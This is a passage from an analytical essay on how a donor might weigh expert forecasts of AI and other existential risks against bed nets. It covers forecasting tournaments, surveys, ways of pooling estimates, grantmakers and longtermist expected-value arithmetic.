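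Over longer periods the groups disagreed much less. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives very bad. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

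Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, took this as a reason for both groups to want many of the same precautions, though with different urgency. That seems right for lasting institutions but less convincing for the donor's research grant. If AI will not overtake humans for another four centuries, tests designed for today's systems will be out of date by the time anyone needs them, while bed nets can save children now. Some sceptics still thought the risk deserved serious attention at their own estimates, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

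Rosenberg and colleagues traced the remaining gap partly to each group's starting assumptions. Sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so they found it hard to believe that humanity would end suddenly. Concerned participants began with the history of more intelligent species, above all humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction as they spread across the continents. Both groups relied on facts, but they disagreed about which facts resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and past cases alone cannot settle that.

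### Estimates for 24 risks from AI

A larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), divided AI risk into parts and consulted 272 AI experts in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

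The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and misaligned AI systems. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as before, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

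The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21%, and the concentration of power averaged 18%. With precautions, the first two averages fell to about 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

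These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, but they cover much smaller catastrophes. A catastrophe in the tournament had to kill around 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues count more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy or privacy. COVID-19 killed many times more than one million people, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. A donor cannot treat the Delphi study's 21.5% as an estimate of existential risk, or turn it into one by multiplying it by a constant.

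The 24 categories overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be added. The published figures are averages, which a few very high estimates can raise, whereas FRI reported medians. The experts rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise, and people who choose to specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others.

The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, although their overall ratings of harm tended to cluster around the middle level. They agreed more about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime, than about misalignment, dangerous capabilities, the concentration of power and possible harm to AI systems themselves, which have no past rates to consult. They also had different priorities. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name the three risks that most concerned them, only 27% named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. If people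 had chosen at random, 12.5% would have named each risk.

The study also doesn't assess whether particular precautions would work. Experts estimated how much harm a vaguely described package of precautions would prevent, and they may have imagined quite different packages. The hypothetical donor would learn from their estimates which dangers to look at first, but very little about whether $10 million of research would reduce any of those dangers.

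### Disputes about the route to disaster

Anna and Boris gave the same probability to an AI disaster but expected different causes. Real specialists have disagreed in the same way. In a survey published in 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. In one scenario, a single superintelligent system took over. In others, many systems gradually gained influence, or people used AI in a war or misused it deliberately. No scenario was a clear favourite. The researchers disagreed considerably, and most had little confidence in their answers. They answered before ChatGPT existed, so the survey may be a poor guide to specialists' views now.

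Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in transcripts of the Lex Fridman interview podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and then to pair optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find where they conflicted.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems will help stop bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

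Koçak and colleagues sorted such conflicts into five types: disagreements about present facts, forecasts, causes (what results an event would have), values (what is desirable) and definitions (what a word means). For existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values, which leaves about 4% for definitions. Present facts made up about 39% of the guests' premises, a much larger share than of their disagreements.

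These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers produced the data. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the paired guests never debated each other, so they had no chance to clear up misunderstandings. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, made the final decision. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196 of them. This suggests the models summarised the arguments well, but deciding whether two arguments really conflict, and whether the conflict is about causes or values, takes more judgement.

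The small share attributed to values is the least certain result. Speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer about 42% of the premises about values by assuming that the speaker's argument made sense. Koçak and colleagues answer that the adversarial collaboration also found causes and forecasts more important than moral differences, even though its participants had weeks to state their values. Agreement between two such different methods is some evidence for the result, but podcast guests and forecasters are both answering questions about what will happen. A donor also has to decide how much those outcomes matter, so values may play a larger part in the donor's decision.

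### What new evidence could settle

The dispute about nuclear winter is probably the easiest to narrow, because much of it concerns a physical quantity. Smoke from very large forest fires sometimes reaches the stratosphere, as it did from Australia in 2019 and 2020, and scientists can compare how high it rises and how long it stays there with their models' predictions. Better surveys of what modern cities contain would also help, though none of this evidence would show how likely a nuclear war is.

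Evidence about engineered pandemics can itself be dangerous, since an experiment that proved a pathogen could kill billions might also show someone how to make it. FRI left its question about engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, and asked it in a survey afterwards. So experts may struggle to settle this dispute in public, even if some of them have relevant evidence.

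Tests of AI systems could narrow some disputes about causes, such as whether systems trained in a certain way acquire aims their makers did not intend. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to draw up 75 forecasting questions about AI risk, hoping to find more informative ones. Forecasts can also be checked once their dates have passed. If humans are still firmly in charge in 2060, people who expected AI to displace them by 2045 will have to revise their views. But the donor has to spend the money before then, and a test of today's systems cannot establish how society would respond to much more powerful ones.

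People can sometimes settle disputes about definitions by saying more exactly what they mean. Whether a million deaths is a catastrophe depends on the threshold, which anyone can choose and state. The phrase "permanently ruin humanity's prospects" is harder to define. Suppose that AI systems ran the world and people lived long, comfortable lives but no longer made any important decisions. Some would call this an existential catastrophe and others a great success, even if they agreed about every fact. A donor who funded work to prevent it would be relying on a judgement about what makes a future worth having, which no test of an AI system could show to be right.

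## Which experts a donor should believe

A donor cannot wait for experts to settle these disputes before spending $10 million, and has no time to become an expert on AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. The donor therefore has to decide whose judgement to rely on.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson who hears two self-described experts give opposite answers, and has no view of their own that they trust, can have a good reason to believe one over the other. Philosophers still use this version of the problem. Jurors face something similar when two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. A juror didn't see what happened, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman named five things a layperson could check about experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track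 records.

### Arguments a layperson can follow

Experts usually rely on some claims that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only other experts can check them. How high soot would rise from a burning city is esoteric for nearly every donor. A donor can still watch two experts debate it. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the donor can't tell whether the answers are correct. Goldman warns that this test is delicate because a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than they are.

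Debate has not clearly settled the experts' disagreement about AI. In FRI's 2023 project, the two sides understood each other's arguments but still disagreed widely.

Laypeople can follow many arguments about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) looked at the reasons that participants in FRI's 2022 tournament gave for their forecasts. One was that, because computers run faster in the cold, an AI system might cool the planet and accidentally wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the forecasters were speculating much as anyone might, without special knowledge. If so, a donor can judge these arguments directly and has little reason to give an expert's opinion of them extra weight. The criticism applies less to narrower questions, such as whether a certain way of training AI systems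 gives them aims their makers did not intend. Researchers have run experiments on such questions, and a layperson would struggle to interpret the results.

### When agreement adds little

It seems natural to side with the majority of experts. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why this can be a mistake.

Suppose the donor thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert would believe it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The expert's belief is then evidence favouring the claim by 2 to 1, so the donor's credence should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same conclusion independently, the combined evidence favours the claim by 4 to 1, and the credence should rise to 4/5. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence, because it would have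 occurred whether the claim was true or false. The donor's credence should then stay at 2/3, however many such followers there are.

Someone who copies the first expert's opinion 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. This could be true because the second expert has separate evidence, as when two observatories track the same asteroid, or because they looked hard for faults in the first expert's reasoning and would probably have found any serious one.

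*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk asked 241 AI language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in an earlier survey. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements, because the models have learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A donor who treated the answers as 241 independent estimates would be counting some of the same human opinions many times.

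Selection can make agreement uninformative even when nobody copies anyone. If an organisation hires only people who already believe that AI is very dangerous, its staff will agree about the danger whether or not it is real, and the donor won't hear from people who considered the question and disagreed. This may have affected the 2022 tournament, since many of its experts had attended effective altruism meetings. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection probably inflates estimates of AI risk more generally, since people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups already worried about extinction.

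Selection may also make surveys understate the risk. People who think AI could kill everyone may refuse to help build it, so a survey of engineers at AI companies would miss them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI. A donor choosing between bed nets and AI research doesn't have that reason to look only for overestimates.

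### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as a record of agreement, since examiners award it to people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. Its value therefore depends on whether the examiners are right and whether the credential covers the donor's question.

An astronomer's training covers most of what a donor needs to know about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. No qualification covers human extinction from AI in the same way. A doctorate in machine learning helps someone judge whether developers could detect an AI system's bad aims, but it helps much less in judging how governments would respond if they did. Mizrahi argues more generally, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts suffer from much the same biases as novices. If so, donors have more reason to be cautious about experts who rarely find out whether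 they were right than about astronomers, who can check their predictions against the sky every night.

Experts' interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' researchers need not have lied, because interests can also affect sincere judgements, and companies may choose to study their more promising drugs.

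People on both sides of the AI dispute have a financial stake in it. Many safety researchers depend for their salaries on donors who take the danger seriously, and employees of AI companies own shares that could lose value if governments slowed the technology down. Because both sides have such interests, the interests don't give a donor a reason to trust one side more than the other. It may be more useful to look for advice that goes against the adviser's interests, such as a safety researcher telling the donor that their own speciality already has enough money.

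### The track record so far

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to believe. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore check an astronomer's past predictions without learning astronomy.

The 2022 tournament offers a check of this kind, because events had settled 38 of its 172 questions by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Among superforecasters and experts, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. That is about the gap between an average forecaster and one slightly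 above average. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
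| Their score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results give some reason to trust the experts about AI, but less than four independent results would, because faster general progress in language models would raise all of them. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts may simply expect more progress in the technologies they study, which would make their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' only when a field advances quickly.

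Individual forecasters from both groups were no more accurate than two simple methods, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. So a donor would usually do better to rely on the median of many forecasts than to search for the best forecaster, at least on questions like these.

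The results do much less to settle who is right about extinction. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried. Even a strong correlation would need careful interpretation, because predicting next year's test scores takes different knowledge from predicting whether people will keep control of systems that don't exist yet. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on long-run forecasts comes slowly and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

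Scoring rules can also barely penalize large errors about rare events. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is one in a million, but a forecaster says 1%. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster's penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001. On an ordinary question about something that doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. That difference of 0.05 is as large as the total penalty for 500 such overestimates of the disaster.

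Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The other is clearly better, but showing this reliably would take around a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common measure. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give higher probabilities.

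### How much weight to give each side

If two experts do equally well on the five checks, the donor might give their opinions equal weight. Philosophers have debated a similar rule for people who disagree with each other. David Christensen imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and another is equally confident that it is $45. They have been right equally often in the past. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident, because neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga defends a general version, now called the equal-weight view. On this view, when people disagree with someone they had considered equally reliable, they should think the other person is as likely to be right as they are. They should not consider that person less reliable merely for reaching a different answer.

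Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person used the evidence. Suppose that the data on an asteroid support a 10% chance of impact. One astronomer reasons correctly and says 10%, while another makes a subtle mistake and says 50%. If both should move to 30%, the data and the first astronomer's better reasoning no longer affect what they should believe. Kelly thinks both should take account of the disagreement, but the original data still count, so the reasonable view lies closer to 10%. Defenders of equal weight reply that the second astronomer also feels sure of having reasoned correctly, so the two can't tell whose reasoning to favor.

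The donor is outside the dispute over AI and has no calculation of their own to defend, so giving both sides equal weight is more attractive. But Kelly's point still matters wherever the donor can inspect the evidence. If Anna and Boris disagree about what AI systems did in a published test, the donor can ask a third person to read the test. The donor has little to consult except the two opinions when the disagreement is about how governments will behave in 2060.

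Elga also admits that his view gives less guidance in messy disputes. People who disagree about abortion often also disagree about many related moral questions, so each side has reasons to think the other unreliable. The participants in FRI's 2023 project were in a similar position, because they disagreed about the starting assumptions one would use to judge who is a good forecaster of AI risk.

### Pooling two estimates

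A donor who gives each side equal weight still has to choose how to combine their estimates. In the tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

The arithmetic mean of the two figures is (0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%. This is correct if the donor thinks that one of the groups is right and that each is equally likely to be.

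The geometric mean is the square root of the two figures' product, √(0.38% × 3%) ≈ 1.07%. Each figure differs from this result by a factor of about 2.8. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to estimate the same risk and tend to err by a factor, so that an estimate three times too high is as likely as one three times too low. Statisticians often prefer to average odds this way instead of probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, and for risks this small they give almost the same answer, again about 1.07%.

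Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that arithmetic means mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, because a few high figures dominate the result. Arithmetic means do misrepresent what most forecasters think, but a donor who wants to maximise expected value has a reason to use them, since a small chance that the danger is great adds a lot to the expected benefit of reducing it. The high estimates should dominate if they have a fair chance of being right. If they come from a group whose members all learned from one another, the donor should give them less weight before taking either mean. Putting nine-tenths of the weight on the superforecasters lowers the arithmetic mean from 1.69% to 0.64%, a larger change than switching from one mean to the other would make.

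A donor should also be careful about how to average the advisers' estimates. Anna thought the AI grant would cut the total risk by four in a million, Boris by one in a million, and Clara not at all. The arithmetic mean is about 1.7 in a million. The geometric mean is zero because Clara's estimate is zero, so using it would let one sufficiently confident sceptic veto any grant. Averaging each step separately and then multiplying gives too high a figure. The advisers' average probability of a disaster from loss of control is 3%, and on average they think the grant would remove 0.67 ten-thousandths of that risk, which gives two in a million. This combines Anna's high estimate of the risk with Boris's high estimate of the grant's effect, as if the same person held both. The donor should ask each adviser for a final estimate and average those.

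### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should base public policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways and that all three fail here.

Nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction from AI for forecasters to estimate its likelihood by counting how often similar events have happened. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

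A forecaster could also calculate the probability from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and use physics to work out how much dust a large one would raise. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could defend with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show skill at forecasting an event so rare and unprecedented. If policymakers must use such forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters did better than subject experts. FRI later found that the two groups were almost equally accurate on 38 questions. This weakens the case for preferring superforecasters, though the result is little evidence of how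 well either group can forecast extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about governments. They think a state that restricts what people may do with AI owes those people reasons they can accept, and that an unexplained guess isn't good enough. They say forecasts may still help companies and other private decision makers, which include a donor who pays for research or respirators. But a donor who pays for a campaign to restrict AI is trying to change what other people may do, so the campaign also owes those people reasons they can accept. Even a donor who owes nobody an explanation has to consider whether the forecasts are accurate.

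Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. Hickman disclosed working for Metaculus, a forecasting website. One common argument for using such probabilities is that donors rely on them even when they refuse to state a number. Suppose the AI grant would do more good than nets if the chance of a disaster from loss of control were above 1%, and less good if it were below. A donor who buys the nets is then acting as if the chance is below 1%, even if they say that nobody can know it.

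This argument is right about the choice, but the choice implies only that the probability is on one side of a threshold, and a donor who dislikes relying on guesses may have chosen nets for that reason instead. Needing a number also doesn't make any particular number accurate. The threshold is still useful because it shows how much precision the donor needs. If it were 0.01%, the superforecasters' median and the experts' median would both be far above it, and the donor could ignore their disagreement. If it were 1%, the donor's choice would depend on which group they believed.

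Uncertainty also limits what the critics can claim. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that if the risk is so hard to estimate, it is unclear how they could be confident that restrictions would increase it.

### Choosing someone else to choose

Instead of weighing all this, the donor could give the $10 million to a specialist grantmaker. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that wealthy donors should consider doing this with much of their giving. A grantmaker has more time to investigate and may know the applicants. But a donor who can't tell which expert on AI risk to trust will have much the same difficulty choosing a grantmaker, because grantmakers' decisions depend on their own views about AI risk.

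Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, delegates part of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders assessed applications in 2025, nine under their own names. Each recommender stated how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn stated how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software combined their answers, and Tallinn could make final adjustments. The process produced $34.33 million in recommended grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of this as AI funding and $2.5 million as biosecurity funding.

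The recommenders worked in three tracks, which often favoured different organisations. The Main Track recommended $1,423,000 for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, and the Freedom Track recommended $77,000. For PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems, the Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Freedom Track $1,002,000. The Fairness Track recommended nothing for either organisation. These sums probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a recommender has less reason to give to an organisation that others have already funded well. Still, they suggest that donors who followed different tracks would have funded rather different work.

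Even a knowledgeable recommender has limited time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that he spent far more hours than the fund required and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on rules of thumb. He tells readers not to let him or anyone else decide for them which causes matter or which strategies work. He also thinks donors do best where they have local knowledge, because large funders have probably already paid for the most obvious opportunities.

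A donor who finds a good grantmaker may not be able to keep it. In August 2026 EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, announced the closure of its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made grants on existential risks since 2017. One of the fund's managers explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its track record mostly reflects "particular people's judgement", so a new team should not inherit the name. The old managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, and the rest will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. For now the successor will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. A donor who had relied on the old fund to compare AI research with pathogen detection would need to find another grantmaker to do that.

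Some organisations assess grantmakers on donors' behalf. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) describes how hard that has become. Giving What We Can had relied on two funds to reduce catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and one at Longview Philanthropy, but both are closing. It approached eight possible replacements, and only a fund for nuclear weapons policy was ready for an evaluation in 2026. It plans more evaluations in early 2027 and may hold some donations until then. It won't apply its verdict on the old fund to the new one, which seems right if it had assessed the judgement of the people running the old fund.

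Delegation also brings back the problem of independence, because many of the funders, grantmakers and experts know one another. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". It traces many of the field's ideas to two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor.

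The overlaps continue in recent grant rounds. Two of SFF's Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, for which the round recommended $1,607,000. Nearly all of that came from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track, so there is no sign in these figures that the two men steered money to their own organisation. The same round recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure. Lightcone has since started its own grant programme, Lightcone Commons, whose funders include Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers will distribute most of the fund's remaining money through it. One of those managers, Oliver Habryka, started the programme, and Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

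Close ties are common in small fields, and people who know one another's work may judge it better than strangers could. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving also work closely together, but trials and death records can expose a mistake they share about bed nets. A shared mistake about AI risk could last for decades, so a second grantmaker from the same circle would add less than the donor might hope. The donor could instead pay an outsider, such as Clara, to argue against the particular grant.

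## Comparing a small cut in extinction risk with lives saved now

After deciding which experts to believe, the donor can use their estimates to compare the AI grant directly with bed nets. The simplest comparison counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today and weights every life equally.

At GiveWell's estimated cost of $5,000 per life saved, the nets prevent about 2,000 deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. To match the nets, the AI grant must cut the probability of extinction by 2,000 / 8,200,000,000, or about 1 in 4 million.

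The donor has to assume how much the grant would reduce the risk. Suppose that $10 billion of research would remove 1% of the extinction risk from AI, and that smaller sums would remove proportionately less. A $10 million grant would then remove 0.001% of the risk. At the AI experts' median estimate of 3%, the grant would save an expected 0.03 × 0.00001 × 8.2 billion, or 2,460 lives. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would save about 310.

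A donor should therefore fund the research if they believe the experts and buy nets if they believe the superforecasters. The two options save the same number of lives in expectation if the risk is about 2.4%. At 1.69%, the arithmetic mean of the two medians, the research saves about 1,390 lives in expectation, which is fewer than the nets save.

The grant could also do harm, for instance if the research helped companies build more powerful systems sooner. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it cuts the risk as estimated and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the original estimate. Using the experts' figure, it falls from 2,460 lives to about 1,970, slightly fewer than the nets would save.

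| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8.2 billion | Approximate world population |
| Cost of preventing a death with nets | $5,000 | GiveWell's model for Uganda |
| Extinction risk from AI by 2100 | 3% or 0.38% | Median forecasts from 2022 |
| Share of that risk which $10 billion removes | 1% | Assumption |
| Effect of smaller grants | In proportion to spending | Assumption |
| Chance that the grant backfires | 10% | Assumption |

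### How fragile the comparison is

The 1% is the weakest input. Anna and Boris assumed the research would achieve ten times as much. Even Boris's one-in-a-million cut in the total risk would save 8,200 lives in expectation.

Published guesses differ far more than that. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, collects estimates of how much $1 million could improve humanity's chance of survival, ranging from 2 in 100 trillion to 1 in 10 million. The lowest is based on the share of humanity's working hours over the next thousand years that $1 million would buy, and in effect on the assumption that all that work together would change the probability by one percentage point. The highest is based on a guess that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point. To match nets, $1 million has to improve the chance of survival by about 1 in 41 million, so only estimates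 near the top of the range favour the grant. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously.

The pathogen proposal does badly by this measure. Tarsney cites an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who supposed that $250 billion would remove at least 1% of the extinction risk from misused biotechnology. If that risk is 2% this century, their highest figure, and the money removes exactly 1% of it, $10 million saves only about 66 lives. This figure covers only extinction, but respirators would also protect people in much smaller pandemics.

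The AI calculation has a similar gap. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, nine percentage points more than the chance of extinction. If the grant reduced this additional risk by the same proportion as the extinction risk, it would save at least another 740 lives. On the experts' figure, the grant already saved 460 more lives than the nets, so this would more than double its lead.

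Many people alive now will also have died of other causes by 2100, which reduces the benefit. Few of today's adults would still be alive if an AI disaster came in the 2090s. If half of the 8.2 billion had already died, the figure of 2,460 would fall to 1,230. A small child saved from malaria would also probably gain more years than the average victim of extinction would lose.

If the cost of saving a life with nets rises to $15,000, as Berger expects it could, the grant will do better at any risk above 0.8%. The experts' and superforecasters' estimates would still support opposite choices, but their average would now favour the research.

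A government could find the same grant clearly worth its cost. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill pointed out that the US government values preventing one American's death at about $10 million. At 3% risk, the grant would save about 100 American lives in expectation, which would be worth $1 billion at that value. People can therefore support public spending on AI safety and still think a donor should buy nets, which save lives for a tiny fraction of $10 million each.

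### The case for counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent later generations from being born. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that this matters more than anything that happens to people alive today. Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are those that are best for the far future and do most of their good there. The far future starts perhaps a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill agree that bed nets do a great deal of good, but they argue that the best options for the far future do more.

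They first argue that the good money can do in the near future is limited. Their benchmark is bed nets, which cost about $4,000 per life saved, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They doubt that anything with rigorous evidence behind it does much better. They leave out the long-run effects of nets, and admit that nets could be the best way to help the far future too, though they think this unlikely.

Proponents of reducing extinction risk argue that the expected number of future lives is enormous. They estimate this number by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many people it could support.

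| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Humanity settles the solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Humanity settles the Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |

If conscious digital minds are possible, the last figure rises to 10⁴⁵. The expected number of future lives depends mostly on the largest scenarios. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us only halves that number, but a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and 10¹⁴ as a restricted one.

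The next premise is that people can affect which future happens. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it changes everything that follows. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending $1.2 billion on detecting asteroids would cut extinction risk by 1 in 300 billion. On their main estimate, that comes to about 300,000 lives per $100, or 12 million times as many as the same money would save if spent on nets.

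Finally, they assume that the donor should maximise expected value, that a future person's welfare counts as much as anyone else's, and that future lives will be good on average. They think the conclusion still holds under several changes to these assumptions, though perhaps not if the donor refuses to act on very small probabilities, a policy that is itself disputed.

The asteroid example depends heavily on the largest scenarios. With only 10¹⁴ future lives, the $1.2 billion would save about 333 lives, while nets would save 300,000 for the same money. The case for the donor's AI grant doesn't depend on space travel. If the risk is 3%, the grant cuts it by 3 in 10 million, which saves an expected 30 million of the 10¹⁴ lives. If the risk is 0.38%, the grant saves an expected 3.8 million. Either figure is more than a thousand times what the nets achieve, so the donor would no longer have to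 decide which forecasters to believe.

Even if this is right, it doesn't favour every project with long-term aims. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism concerns only a few risks and a few decisions.

### Why a dangerous future is worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that donors should maximise expected value. He thinks the conclusion still doesn't follow, especially for people who believe existential risk is high. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct in each one. The expected value of the future is then

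v(1 − r) / r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, because humanity will probably not last long, but if r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

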